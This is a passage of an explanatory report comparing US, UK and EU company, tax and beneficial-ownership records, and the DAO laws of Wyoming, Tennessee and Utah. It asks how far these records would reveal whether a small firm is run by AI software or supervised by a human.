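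Every British company needs at least one director who is a natural person, according to the official note on section 155 of the *Companies Act 2006*. Another company can also serve as a director, but not as the only one. If a private company has only one director, that director must therefore be human. A public company, which needs two, could have one human and one corporate director. The Act doesn't require the human to make any particular share of the decisions.

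Delaware does not require an LLC to have a human manager, so another company can manage it. The registered agent keeps the details of a human contact, but that person only has to receive documents. State law's demand for a responsible human is therefore weakest for LLCs, where it would matter most because most of the arguments about AI-run companies rely on that form.

### The individual named to the tax authority

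Federal tax procedure fills some of this gap. Form SS-4, the application for a business's tax number (its employer identification number), has a line for the "responsible party". IRS staff guidance requires this to be an individual with a valid Social Security or taxpayer number, unless the applicant is a government body. A foreign individual without such a number can write "foreign" instead. Companies could once name another company, but the IRS ended that in 2019. Only governmental bodies and the military kept the exemption, The Progressive Accountant reported at the time.

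The rule applies to both LLCs and corporations, but not to every company. An LLC with one owner and no employees, like either of the kitchenware retailers, often doesn't need its own number for federal income tax, though its bank will usually want one.

The IRS generally defines the responsible party as whoever ultimately owns or controls the entity, or exercises "ultimate effective control" over it. The instructions for a related form, which The Tax Adviser quoted in 2014, added that the individual's position must allow them "as a practical matter" to control, manage or direct the entity and what happens to its money. A right to the entity's property is not enough without that authority, so a child who only benefits from a company does not qualify.

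The IRS also tells applicants not to list nominees, whom it describes as having little or no control over the entity's assets. A nominee may handle the state paperwork that creates a company, but the company must identify its real responsible party before it applies for an employer identification number.

This rule probably comes closest, among the American rules on naming people, to requiring a business to identify who runs it. Both retailers can still give a truthful name. The supervising signatory plainly qualifies. The other signatory never looks at the software's decisions but also qualifies, because the definition depends on what an individual is able to do, and both signatories have the power to overrule any decision, empty the bank account or close the firm. A firm whose operating agreement left no human able to overrule the software would have no truthful name to enter, because no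 individual would fit the definition.

Most filings describe a company only as it was on the day it began, but companies must also report a new responsible party within 60 days, on Form 8822-B. This duty applies when one individual replaces another, so it doesn't catch a firm that drifts from human to AI control under the same founder. If the founder stops reviewing the software's decisions, the company has nothing to report, because the founder is still the responsible party. An LLC that lost its last member would have a change to report, but no individual to name as the new responsible party.

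ClawBank's agent Manfred reportedly obtained a tax number for Aineko LLC. If the application followed the Form SS-4 rule, it named a human, so the episode doesn't show that the IRS will give a number to a company with no people.

Like other tax information, the name is confidential, so a supplier with an unpaid bill could not look it up.

### Identity checks in the United Kingdom

A form that requires a human name can still receive a false one. Companies House, the UK's company registry, used to accept most of what companies told it, but it now checks that the people named exist. The checks started on 18 November 2025, according to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026). A new company cannot form until its directors have verified their identity. Its "people with significant control", the UK's term for beneficial owners, have another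 14 days. They are usually anyone with more than a quarter of the shares or votes. Existing directors had to verify in the year after the checks began, when their company's annual confirmation statement fell due.

When the scheme began, Companies House (2025) explained that people can verify their identity with a government app, by answering security questions online, or in person at a Post Office. They can also use an authorised firm, such as an accountant. Each person then receives a personal code to attach to the roles they hold.

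Many people put off verifying their identity. By the end of June 2026, official figures showed that only 55% of directors and 42% of people with significant control had told Companies House of their verified identity (Geary, 2026, *Millions of directors still unverified*). At 11 November, 88.1% of companies had met the requirements tied to their confirmation statement, and a further 11.4% were on a route to compliance or enforcement (Salvador, 2026, *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*). The increase was clearly large, but these figures don't measure it exactly because the June ones count people and the November ones count companies.

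The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) announced the first prosecutions of directors in September. Companies House starts with reminders, then moves to financial penalties and court cases. It also plans to mark the public entries of companies whose officers have missed the deadline.

These checks led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data and found 14,000 inaccurate addresses for people with significant control. The corrections equal about 0.6% of the 12 million appointments that Companies House has verified. This is useful evidence about the register's accuracy, but the true error rate is probably higher, because the people who verified promptly are likely to be those whose details were correct. Any companies with invented directors would be among those that haven't complied, along with a much larger number of dormant firms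 and firms whose owners forgot.

The UK checks the identity of a company's human directors, but its scheme does not yet cover some other roles. In March 2025, DLA Piper (2025) expected verification for corporate directors, and for the officers of companies that control other companies, to arrive later in 2026 or in 2027. Individuals who file documents on a company's behalf will not have to verify their identity before the end of 2027, according to PKF Francis Clark (2026).

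In an ACAMS Today column published three months before the scheme became compulsory, Andres Knobel gave the UK's formation form as an example of a procedure that requires a person only implicitly, by asking for each initial shareholder's name and address. He worried that software could supply false details and a fabricated passport image, and proposed that countries suspend remote company formation until they can reliably tell real video from fake. Until then, a human would have to prove their existence in person, perhaps at a police station or a bank, and countries could require that person to be a resident. The British scheme meets part of this concern by verifying identity, but people can do this from home and don't have to live in the UK.

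A firm with no people would be considerably harder to register in the UK than in Delaware. It would have to impersonate a real person well enough to pass the identity check, which is a crime and leaves a victim who might complain. But if the two retailers moved to London, both signatories would verify their identities at the Post Office, and the register would show two real people.

### Ownership reports in the United States

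Congress tried to collect similar information from American companies, though without making it public. The Corporate Transparency Act, which became law on 1 January 2021, required companies to tell FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime office, which individuals owned at least 25% of them or exercised substantial control over them. Reporting began in January 2024 and covered tens of millions of companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026).

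The Act exempted large operating companies, on the theory that the authorities already know who runs them. To qualify, a company needed more than 20 full-time employees in the United States, more than $5 million in gross receipts on its last federal tax return, and a physical office in the country. Neither retailer, with $3 million in sales and no employees, would have qualified. A staffless company with $500 million in sales would also have had to report, unless another exemption covered it. The original law was, by accident, rather well suited to covering AI-directed firms, because this exemption removed only companies with employees from the database.

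The law hardly had time to work. Federal courts blocked the reporting rule in late 2024 and early 2025, the Supreme Court lifted one of the blocks in January 2025, and the requirement took effect again on 18 February. Less than two weeks later, the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the requirement against US citizens or domestic companies, and an interim rule formally exempted them in March.

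In August 2026, FinCEN made the exemption permanent and said it would delete what US persons had already reported. Now only companies formed abroad that register to do business in a US state must report, and they report only their foreign owners. A foreign company with only American owners still files a report, but leaves the owners out.

The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in December 2025 that the Act was within Congress's power and did not on its face violate the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. The Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges to the Act in October 2026, as MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court* reported. The Act is therefore valid, but almost no American company has to do anything to comply with it.

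Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October 2026 to overturn the exemption. They argue that FinCEN has in effect rewritten the Act by exempting nearly everyone Congress meant to cover, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*. The Dispute Index's *21 states sue over Treasury rule ending U.S. company ownership reports* (2026) reports that the states put the share of exempted entities at over 99.9% and want to stop FinCEN from deleting old reports, which it plans to finish doing by February 2027. The Treasury replies that the Act allows it to exempt classes of companies and that the reports were not worth the burden on small businesses. The exemption stands unless a court vacates it. If FinCEN deletes the old reports first, a victory for the states would restore the duty to report but might not bring those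 reports back.

The FACT Coalition, which campaigns for financial transparency, says the final rule disregards more than a decade of evidence about how networks of American shell companies obstruct investigations. It also cites the Government Accountability Office, a federal auditor, which found that the exemption is so broad that action is needed on the risks from domestic shell companies. *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that banks have also lost a database they had hoped to use in their own checks on customers. Banks still have a separate duty to ask about owners.

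New York is the only state that has passed a comparable law. Business Law Today's *What Fresh Hell Can This Be?* says it covers only LLCs, while the federal Act covered most kinds of company. When the law took effect on 1 January 2026, hardly anyone had to report, because its definitions are tied to the federal ones. The legislature had passed a bill to separate them, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it on 19 December 2025. She wrote in a memo that additional requirements on LLCs were not in the state's interest (quoted in Morgan Lewis, 2026). New York's Department of State then confirmed that only LLCs formed outside the United States have to file (Baker McKenzie, 2026). These make up 0.04% of the LLCs in the country, according to Reinvent Albany's *Confirmation Hochul Veto Has Wrecked Key NYS Anti-Money-Laundering Law* (2026).

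Troutman Pepper Locke points out that a new state law or a new federal rule could still extend the New York law to American LLCs. The lawsuit in Oregon might therefore affect the New York law too.

Both retailers would have filed accurate reports under the original federal rule, so none of this changes the comparison between them. The exemption mainly affects firms that would have struggled to name anyone, such as an LLC with no members or two LLCs that own each other.

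### How the European Union differs

The EU has kept its ownership registers. A 2015 directive requires every member state to have a central register of companies' beneficial owners. If a company cannot identify any beneficial owner, its senior managers count as its beneficial owners, so the register should contain a human name even when nobody meets the test of ownership or control. This partly addresses Knobel's worry about companies whose owners fit no definition, but the named manager may control very little.

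The EU's Court of Justice struck down general public access to beneficial ownership registers in November 2022. Authorities, banks and people who show a legitimate interest can still consult them.

Member states vary more in their rules for directors. Germany requires the managing director of its standard limited company, the GmbH, to be a natural person, while France allows another company to be president of a popular company form, the SAS. EU law also obliges member states to offer online formation for at least some private companies, which Knobel notes can take less than two hours in Estonia. The EU is therefore stricter than the United States about requiring companies to name their owners, but no stricter about requiring anyone to meet those owners.

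### Whether anyone checks, and what they learn

*Global Shell Games*, a field experiment by Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman that LoPucki cites, is the best-known test of whether formation agents, the firms that set up companies, insist on a real identity. The researchers emailed these firms under invented names, posing as consultants who wanted a company. They randomly varied the emails, so that some came from supposed customers from countries with a reputation for corruption, some mentioned the international rules on identifying customers, and some offered extra money for confidentiality. They then recorded which identity documents the firms demanded in their replies.

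Besides the lax replies that LoPucki reports, the researchers found that reminding firms of the rules did little to make them comply. Firms in well-known tax havens asked for documents more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States, the reverse of what most people expected.

None of these customers existed, so the experiment is fairly direct evidence about firms with no people. Many agents were apparently ready to start work for a customer without checking that the customer existed. But the researchers stopped before buying the companies, so some agents might have asked for documents later. The emails are also more than a decade old. In the UK, at least, the agent's checks now matter less because directors have to verify their identity anyway.

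The experiment is much less relevant to the AI-directed retailer, whose signatory has a real passport and would send it to any agent who asked. The retailer would still have its company even if every agent had demanded certified documents.

| Record | Must it name a human? | Does anyone check the identity? | Must it change if the same human stops reviewing decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware corporation's directors | Yes, if it has a board | Apparently not | No |
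| Delaware LLC's manager | No | Apparently not | No |
| IRS responsible party | Yes | Partly, through a taxpayer number | No |
| UK company's directors | At least one | Yes | No |
| US company's report to FinCEN | No report since March 2025 | No | No |

The last column contains only one answer because legislators wrote these rules to find hidden people. The Corporate Transparency Act, for example, does not count someone as a beneficial owner if they act as a nominee for "another individual". British law recognises a "shadow director", a person whose instructions the official directors usually follow. Under both rules, an investigator looks past the person on the form for the person behind them, but the AI-directed retailer has nobody behind its signatory. The signatory is a nominee in the ordinary sense, because something else makes the decisions, but not in the Act's sense, because software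 is not an individual. An investigator who applied the definitions correctly would therefore identify only the signatory.

Better identity checks might still expose nominees who act for many companies. Each verified person in the UK uses the same personal code for every role, so Companies House should be able to see when one person directs several hundred unrelated companies. That would justify an inquiry, whether the person was fronting for a criminal or for software. The results Companies House published in November 2026 don't include a count of such people. This check also wouldn't reveal a founder who has one company and no longer follows what it does.

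The rules on names therefore support the weak claim, that an outsider could find a human to hold accountable, better in the UK than in the United States. In the UK, anyone can look up a company's directors, and most companies now meet the identity rules. In the United States, the IRS may hold the only official record of who controls a small LLC, and it can't show that record to the public. Even in the UK, the accountable person might know nothing about the business, but they would have the legal power to stop it.

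These rules provide almost no support for the strong claim that an outsider would recognise the software's role. The exception is a firm that can't find any human to name, and even then the rules help only if somebody checks the name it gives.

Researchers could settle the weak claim fairly cheaply. They could draw a random sample of small companies in Delaware and the UK, try to reach the human named for each, and record how many exist, know they hold the position and can produce the accounts. Repeating the *Global Shell Games* emails under today's rules would show whether formation agents have become more careful.

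Testing the strong claim would require a different study, in which interviewers find out whether the named person reviews decisions. They might ask the signatories of 1,000 small online retailers to explain a recent price change or choice of supplier. Suppose 10 of the firms are AI-directed and none of their signatories can explain. If 5% of the 990 owners who do supervise their firms can't explain either, because they have forgotten or never kept notes, there would be about 50 more failures. Only 10 of the roughly 60 failures would come from AI-directed firms, and the interviewers would need the companies' internal records to identify them.

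## What DAO company laws in Wyoming, Tennessee and Utah make public

In a few American states, founders can form a type of company by publicly declaring that computer code helps to run it. Wyoming created this type in 2021 and Tennessee in 2022, and Utah's law took effect in 2024. These laws come closer than any others in force to a public register of companies run by software, although legislators wrote them for cryptocurrency groups, not AI.

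A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group whose members usually vote with digital tokens. It works through smart contracts, which are programs that carry out fixed steps when fixed conditions are met. They run on a blockchain, a shared record kept by many computers. For example, a smart contract might pay a supplier from the group's funds once the holders of more than half the tokens have approved.

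### Wyoming

Wyoming treats a DAO as an LLC with extra rules. The *Wyoming Decentralized Autonomous Organization Supplement* (2021) requires the company's founding document, the articles of organization, to state that it is a DAO. Its registered name must include "DAO", "LAO" or "DAO LLC", so anyone the company invoices can see the label. The company must also give prominent notice that members' rights may differ from those in other LLCs.

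The original law let founders describe the company as either member-managed or "algorithmically managed". In an algorithmically managed company, the smart contract held the power to manage unless the articles or operating agreement provided otherwise. Somebody had to be able to update the contract. If founders chose neither, the law presumed that members managed the company. According to the Wyoming Secretary of State's guide for applicants, *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO)* (2021), founders only had to fill in the ordinary LLC form, pick "Decentralized Autonomous Organization" from a drop-down menu, add the required statements and pay $100.

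Within a year, Wyoming legislators dropped the idea of a company managed by code alone. The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 16, Senate* (2022) requires the articles to establish how the members will manage the DAO, "including to what extent the management will be conducted algorithmically". The members now manage the DAO, either alone or together with smart contracts, and Counsel Stack's *Wyoming § 17-31-109* gives the same rule for 2026. The National Law Review's *With New DAO Law on the Books, Utah Joins Race with Wyoming* (2023) suggests that legislators were concerned about accountability, because nobody can hold a smart contract liable for a harmful decision.

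The statement about the extent of algorithmic management could differ between the two kitchenware retailers, unlike their registry, ownership and responsible-party records. Suppose both used a smart contract for some payments and registered as Wyoming DAOs. The supervising owner could truthfully write that software proposes prices and suppliers and that the owner reviews them, while the other owner would have to write that software decides. After formation, a DAO has to amend its articles if they contain a false statement, so an owner who stopped reviewing decisions would presumably have to correct the articles. But the law doesn't define algorithmic management or provide a scale for it, and an owner who means to review decisions but seldom does might honestly write that the owner reviews them.

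Founders must also file a public identifier for any smart contract that directly manages or operates the company, so that outsiders can look up the code. State senator Chris Rothfuss told a committee in January 2023 that the state occasionally received only a web page with a white paper describing the project, according to Jean (2023), in *Ambiguous Federal Regs On Digital An Opportunity For Wyoming, Says State Senator*. The 2022 amendments already required the secretary of state to dissolve any company that didn't supply a missing identifier within 30 days. The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 54, Senate* (2023) then clarified that the identifier must be an address that identifies a smart contract. Secretary of State Chuck Gray told the committee that this change would have no fiscal impact, which suggests that his office wasn't planning to pay anyone to read the contracts.

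A Wyoming DAO must dissolve if it approves no proposals and takes no action for a year, if all its members withdraw, or if it is "no longer under the control of at least one (1) natural person". Any interested party can ask a court to dissolve it on these grounds. These rules seem to prevent anyone from running Bayern's memberless LLC as a Wyoming DAO for long. They are much less of a problem for the AI-directed retailer, because the law doesn't define control and the signatory's power to intervene would probably be enough, as it is for the IRS's responsible party. A creditor using the control rule would also need reason to suspect that no human was in control.

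Since 2024, Wyoming has also offered a legal form that requires far less disclosure. The Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act* (2024) is for groups of at least 100 members with a nonprofit purpose. They can trade at a profit, but must put the money towards that purpose and cannot pay dividends. Such an association can govern itself entirely through smart contracts, with no administrator. It doesn't have to keep a list of members and files no smart-contract identifier. Naming an agent to receive legal papers is optional, so the association might not appear in the state registry. The two retailers couldn't use this form, because each has one owner who keeps the profit.

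### Tennessee and Utah

The Tennessee General Assembly's *Public Chapter No. 852*, which became law in April 2022, closely follows Wyoming's original version but leaves out the word "autonomous". Founders state that the company is a decentralized organization, put "DO" or "DAO" in its name, include a similar notice about members' rights and give a public identifier for the smart contract. They may also state whether the members or the smart contract will manage the company. If they don't, the law presumes the members will.

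The Tennessee act does not require a natural person to be in control. Founders can choose to vest management in the smart contract, provided that the contract can be amended. The act also accepts a "published whitepaper" as the public identifier, which is the kind of filing that Wyoming's legislators wanted to stop. A whitepaper might explain what the founders intend the code to do, but a reader couldn't use it to check what the code does.

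Utah created a separate legal entity for DAOs instead of adapting the LLC. The law has been in force since 1 January 2024, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Utah “DAOs” and Don’ts*. Under *Utah Code § 48-5-201*, at least one organiser must be an individual, and the certificate must give that individual's name, street address and mailing address. The certificate must also name a legal representative, who handles tasks that can't be done on a blockchain, such as signing an ordinary contract. Every registered DAO must also keep a registered agent (Utah Business, 2023).

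Utah also requires a DAO to run on a blockchain that anyone can use and to have a unique public address where people can monitor its transactions, according to the National Law Review. Under *Utah Code § 48-5-201* (FindLaw, 2025), the DAO doesn't exist until it has submitted evidence that it meets the requirements, although it can redact its by-laws to protect members' privacy. The Utah Legislature's original bill defined "quality assurance" as a security review of the DAO's code. Such a review would look for flaws that a thief could exploit, so a program could pass without anyone establishing who or what gives it instructions.

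But Utah has no category for a company managed by a smart contract. A Utah DAO's by-laws set out how it is managed, which the National Law Review takes to mean that its members manage it. Of the three states, Utah most clearly requires a DAO to name a human, and Wyoming most clearly requires a description of what the software does.

| State | What founders declare | Which human they must name | Who checks the declaration |
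|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | That the company is a DAO, how far algorithms manage it, and where to find the smart contract | None, because the registered agent can be a firm | The state checks that there is an identifier, and a court can examine human control if someone petitions |
| Tennessee | That the company is a decentralized organization and where to find the smart contract or a white paper, with management by smart contract as an optional statement | None, because the registered agent can be a firm | Apparently nobody, beyond accepting the filing |
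| Utah | That the organisation is a DAO and that its code meets the formation requirements | An individual organiser | The state receives evidence about the code, but how closely it looks is unclear |

The Marshall Islands, a Pacific country that registers many foreign-owned companies, passed a law in 2022 that also lets DAOs register as LLCs.

### How many companies have registered

Very few companies use these laws. Jean reported that nearly 500 DAOs had registered in Wyoming by January 2023. The Wyoming Legislature's *Summary of Proceedings* (2025) reports 472 active ones in May 2025. Delaware has almost 5,000 registered businesses for each active Wyoming DAO. Tennessee had fewer than five registrations in July 2022, three months after its law took effect, according to Kramer Levin's *The Rise and Recognition of the DAO*. Utah doesn't seem to publish a count.

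The Wyoming figure covers every DAO, including those whose members vote on everything. Nobody seems to have counted how many declare that algorithms do most of the managing, but the articles are public, and a researcher could probably read all 472 sets in a week or two.

Colin Crossman, who runs the business division of the Wyoming Secretary of State's office, told legislators in May 2025 that dissolutions had risen at the end of 2024, probably because of uncertainty about ownership reports under the Corporate Transparency Act. Some owners may have closed their DAOs to avoid naming themselves, and others to avoid paperwork for projects they had abandoned. Registrations later picked up again.

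There doesn't seem to be any reported case in which Wyoming dissolved a DAO because no human controlled it. The best-documented dispute between the state and a DAO is over whether the tokens that American CryptoFed DAO hands out are securities, which doesn't depend on how much of the company is automated. The company describes its litigation with the Secretary of State's office in *Regulatory Clarity for Intrastate Token Issuance by Wyoming DAOs and DUNAs* (2026). By its account, a district court ruled against it on this point in March 2026, and it then appealed to the Wyoming Supreme Court. The company's *Due Process Violations by the Wyoming Secretary of State’s Office* (2026) lists five ways in which it thinks the office treated it unfairly. Two human organisers, Scott Moeller and Xiaomeng Zhou, signed both documents, so the state had no trouble identifying people to deal with.

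### How courts found people behind unregistered DAOs

Registration is optional, so many DAOs have no legal entity. Two California cases about the same cryptocurrency project show what can happen to the people involved in such DAOs.

The project, bZx, let people lend and trade cryptocurrency through smart contracts. In 2021 its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, transferred control from their LLC to a DAO, which later took the name Ooki. A hacker stole about $55 million from bZx that November, and some customers who lost money sued in *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*. In March 2023, a federal court in San Diego held that the customers had plausibly alleged that the DAO was a general partnership, a business whose owners are personally liable for its debts. The alleged partners were the people and firms that held voting tokens, including the founders and two investors. The court let the claims proceed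 without deciding whether any of these holders had to pay.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives trading, brought the second case. In September 2022 it settled with the founders and their LLC for $250,000 and sued Ooki DAO for running an unregistered trading business. The DAO had no office or registered agent, so the CFTC delivered the lawsuit through the help chat on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its online forum. The court accepted this but also told the CFTC to serve at least one identifiable token holder if possible, and it served Bean and Kistner. Nobody came to court to defend the DAO, so in June 2023 the court entered a default judgment ordering it to pay a $643,542 penalty and shut down its website.

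The founders were already publicly known because they had run the business through an ordinary company, and the courts didn't find them by examining the code. Both cases support the weak claim that a human can be found, at least when a project has well-known founders. They provide much less evidence about a business whose founder was never public. The partnership theory also requires people who share ownership of a business, and would not make a program a partner.

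The DAO laws would have made the CFTC's task easier, because a DAO company in any of the three states must have a registered agent. But they also limit members' liability, which the National Law Review presents as a main reason to register, particularly after these two cases. Utah makes an exception if a DAO refuses to obey a court judgment. Members who voted against paying it can then be liable in proportion to their voting rights, though a creditor would first have to identify them.

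### Smart contracts and AI models

A smart contract follows rules written in advance. The National Law Review gives the example of a DAO's vending machine that uses customers' money to reorder stock and pay for maintenance. An AI model that chooses kitchenware suppliers makes judgements that nobody specified beforehand. It would also normally run on ordinary servers, because running a large model on a blockchain is impractical.

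If an AI model ran a DAO, it would probably do so by controlling a blockchain address. The DAO's public smart contract might let that address spend up to $10,000 a week. Anyone could read this limit and watch the payments, but they couldn't tell from either whether a person or an AI model was choosing what to buy.

Most DAOs are run by their members rather than by code. According to *Governance Risks in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs)* (Plöschberger, Buller and Ballandies, 2026), members typically discuss proposals in online forums and vote with their tokens, and smart contracts carry out what they approve. The research it reviews finds that a few holders often have most of the votes and that many others don't vote.

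Plöschberger and colleagues count the public, traceable record of decisions as one of the strengths of DAOs. This could be very useful, because an ordinary private company keeps such records to itself. But a blockchain records votes by address, and an address doesn't identify its owner. Crossman told Wyoming's legislators that his office had heard concerns about how registered agents record a DAO's owners when they have only digital addresses.

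Public code can also mislead people with good reason to read it carefully. In 2023, an attacker sent the members of Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency service, a proposal that looked almost the same as one they had already approved. They supported it, and a hidden function then let the attacker replace the code and take control of the DAO's voting system. The members missed this even with their own money at stake, so a registry clerk who received only the contract's address would be unlikely to do better.

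*Autonomous Generative LLC*, a set of informal notes from 2023 and 2024, describes a plan to show Wyoming legislators an LLC run by a language model. It suggests requiring such a company to tell outsiders that an algorithm manages it, and letting its registered agent act as the public contact for the humans in control. The existing DAO law only partly meets the first suggestion, through the company's name and articles.

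An AI-directed firm doesn't have to become a DAO. The Wyoming and Tennessee laws don't change the rules for other LLCs, and Utah Business notes that a DAO operating in Utah doesn't have to register. The AI-directed retailer can get limited liability from an ordinary LLC without publishing any code, so it has little reason to become a DAO.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that 5% of AI-directed retailers registered as DAOs and no human-supervised ones did. A DAO label would then prove that a retailer was AI-directed, but a missing label would be only weak evidence of human supervision, because 95% of AI-directed retailers wouldn't have one either. If the odds that a retailer was AI-directed were 1 to 99 before checking for the label, they would fall only to 0.95 to 99 after finding none.

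## What tax returns show and how often they are examined

Anyone who earns business income in the United States has to report it to the IRS, whether or not the business uses Wyoming's DAO label, and a human has to sign the return. The IRS also receives reports from card processors, employers and banks, so it can check some of the figures without asking the firm. For a small private company, tax filings are probably the fullest record that any government receives regularly.

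### The single-owner LLC

The form a business files depends on how tax law classifies it. Hodnette's *Classification of LLCs Under the Check-the-Box Regulations* explains that federal tax law, like Delaware's, disregards a single-owner LLC unless it elects to be a corporation. The kitchenware retailers' profits therefore go on Schedule C of their owners' returns, which would compare roughly like this.

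| Part of the return | Human-supervised retailer | AI-directed retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Business name, activity and address | Online kitchenware shop | The same |
| Line G, whether the owner materially participated | Yes | Probably yes |
| Sales, cost of goods and advertising | About $3 million in sales | The same, except where the reviewer overruled the software |
| Travel, meals and home office | Perhaps some | Perhaps none |
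| Wages | None | None |
| Other expenses | Software subscriptions and fees | The same |
| Signature | One human | One human |

On line G, the owner reports whether they "materially participated" in the operation of the business. Treasury regulations give several ways to qualify, and the best known is to work more than 500 hours in the year. An owner who spent ten hours a week supervising the shop would work 520 hours and could answer yes. An owner who doesn't qualify usually can't use the business's losses to reduce the tax on other income, such as a salary.

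The other signatory might spend ten hours a year signing supplier contracts. But an owner also qualifies by doing substantially all of the work that individuals do in the business, and software is not an individual. Those ten hours are all the human work at the AI-directed retailer, so the signatory can probably answer "yes" truthfully. Work that an investor would do, such as reading the accounts, generally doesn't count, so a signatory who did nothing else would have to answer "no". Many people who own a shop and leave it to a paid manager would also have to answer "no".

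The expenses on Schedule C could give a weaker hint about whether the owner supervises the business. A supervising owner might deduct the cost of visiting a supplier or keeping a home office. An owner who never looks at the business has less reason to do either, but many supervising owners work without a dedicated office and claim neither deduction.

Taxpayers declare, under penalty of perjury, that they have examined the return and believe it to be true. A signatory who doesn't open the return makes a false declaration even if every figure is right, but the signature looks the same as that of someone who read it. Unlike Delaware's certificate of formation, the tax return does require the signatory to review something, though only once a year, and it covers the business's results rather than its decisions. Many taxpayers with human accountants probably don't read their returns closely either.

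### If the retailers were corporations or partnerships

If both owners elected corporate treatment, each LLC would file Form 1120. Officers' pay goes on line 12 and other wages on line 13, according to Fit Small Business' *How to Fill Out Form 1120*. A company must also name any individual who directly owns 20% or more of its voting stock, so each retailer would name its only owner. An officer signs the return, again under penalty of perjury.

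A corporation with receipts of at least $500,000 that deducts officers' pay must also attach Form 1125-E, as TaxAct's *Form 1125-E* notes. The form has a column for the percentage of time each officer devotes to the business. This is one of the few lines on any tax form where the two retailers would plainly differ, since the supervising owner might truthfully enter 25% and the AI-directed retailer's signatory 1%. But the column measures only time, and an owner can make every important decision in an hour a week or spend forty hours packing boxes. If the AI-directed retailer paid its signatory nothing, it would have no officer pay to deduct and wouldn't attach the form.

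Many small companies choose to be S corporations, which pass their profits through to the shareholders' own returns. The IRS expects an owner who works for an S corporation to take a reasonable wage, because payroll taxes apply to wages but not to a share of the profits. An examiner who saw $300,000 of profit and no wage would want to know what work the owner did. The owner of the AI-directed retailer could truthfully say that the software runs the business and that they do almost nothing, which would be a fairly good defence. This may be the only point in the tax system where an owner could save money by telling an official about the software. Owners who do supervise their software would also have a reason to exaggerate how much it does, so an examiner couldn't rely on the owner's answer alone.

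An LLC with two or more members normally files Form 1065, the partnership return, and reports each member's share of the profit on a Schedule K-1. The return must also name a partnership representative, who alone can act for the business in most IRS examinations and whose decisions bind all the partners. If the representative is a company, it must act through a human who is available to meet the IRS in the United States. This supports the weak claim that an outsider could find a responsible human. But the representative doesn't have to be a partner, and could be an accountant who knows nothing about how the firm chooses its suppliers.

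### What other people report

Employers file quarterly payroll returns and a Form W-2 for each employee. Neither retailer has employees, so neither files these forms. If each hired a warehouse worker, the forms would show that the worker existed and what they earned, but not who or what gave them instructions.

Card processors report a merchant's number of transactions and monthly takings on Form 1099-K. The IRS disregards a single-owner LLC, so its form normally carries the owner's name. Businesses that pay an LLC for services may also have to report the payments, unless the LLC has elected to be taxed as a corporation, according to an IRS memo reposted in Ezel's *LLC payments remain reportable absent a corporate election*. The retailers sell pans to households, so the card processor's report matters most for them.

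The IRS received about 4.5 billion of these third-party reports in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Internal Revenue Service Data Book, 2025*. Its computers match them to tax returns and pick out discrepancies. The IRS closed 987,460 such cases that year, according to its *Compliance presence*. Matching is by far the most extensive check on small firms, and it would catch an AI-directed retailer that hid a third of its sales. It would not single out a retailer that reported everything, and software that runs a shop well can presumably total its sales accurately.

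### Large software bills and no wages

Tax forms make it hard to spot a firm that pays a lot for computing and nothing for staff, a pattern that might seem suspicious. Neither Schedule C nor Form 1120 has a separate line for AI. Owners list software under other expenses, in their own words, alongside web hosting and bank fees, and online shops run by people have the same expenses.

The bill might also be small. If the AI-directed retailer's software makes 200 decisions a day at ten cents each, it costs $7,300 a year, or about 0.2% of sales, and the firm would spend many times more on advertising. The human-supervised retailer would pay the same amount, because its software drafts the same decisions before the owner looks at them. Very large computing bills are more distinctive, but a game studio or a start-up that trains its own models would have them too.

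### An LLC with no owner

Neither the IRS nor a court seems to have settled how to classify Bayern's LLC with no members for tax. Federal tax rules classify businesses by their number of owners. Under the regulation reproduced as Tax Notes' *Sec. 301.7701-2 Business entities; definitions*, a business with two or more members is a corporation or a partnership, and a business with only one owner is a corporation or is disregarded. Neither rule covers a business with no owner. The IRS manual for staff who collect tax from LLCs likewise has them check whether the company has one member or several.

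Federal law, not state law, determines whether an organisation is separate from its owners for federal tax purposes, under the eCFR's *§ 301.7701-1 Classification of organizations for federal tax purposes*. A Delaware judge who accepted a memberless LLC would therefore not settle how it pays federal tax.

The easiest case is an LLC whose founder elected to have it taxed as a corporation before leaving. Under the regulations, a change in the number of members doesn't affect that status. The rule probably wasn't written with zero members in mind, but its wording covers that situation, so the company would go on filing Form 1120.

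Without an election, the LLC was disregarded for tax while the founder owned it, and its income belonged on the founder's return. Once the founder leaves, there is no other owner's return to report it on. Treating the company as a trust might work if it merely looked after property for somebody. But *Checklist* (Brown, 2026) lists running an active business as a factor in favor of classifying a foundation as a corporation, and foundations also have no owners in the usual sense. American nonprofit corporations have no shareholders and are still corporations for tax. So the IRS would most likely classify a trading company with no members as a corporation, and few judges would accept that it owed no tax because nobody owned it.

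LoPucki's alternative is two LLCs that own each other. By default, each would be disregarded as a part of the other, so an investigator who followed the rules literally would never reach a taxpayer. Adding a human member in name only may not change this, because in a private ruling on a two-member LLC, the IRS declined to count a member who had no share of the profits or capital and no say in management.

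These companies would have trouble with tax even if the IRS settled their status. A corporate return needs an officer's signature, and a company with no people has no officer. If the company filed nothing, its card processor would still report its sales to the IRS, possibly under the founder's old tax number. The IRS might then write to the founder about $3 million in sales, which would reveal the arrangement fairly quickly.

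Avi-Yonah, Salama and colleagues (2025), in *Boden Lecture*, propose making each AI program a legal person in its own corporate shell and taxing it at a higher rate the more harm it does. Their proposal assumes that a corporate owner puts the program in its shell, so it wouldn't settle how the IRS should classify a company with no owner.

### How often the IRS examines a business

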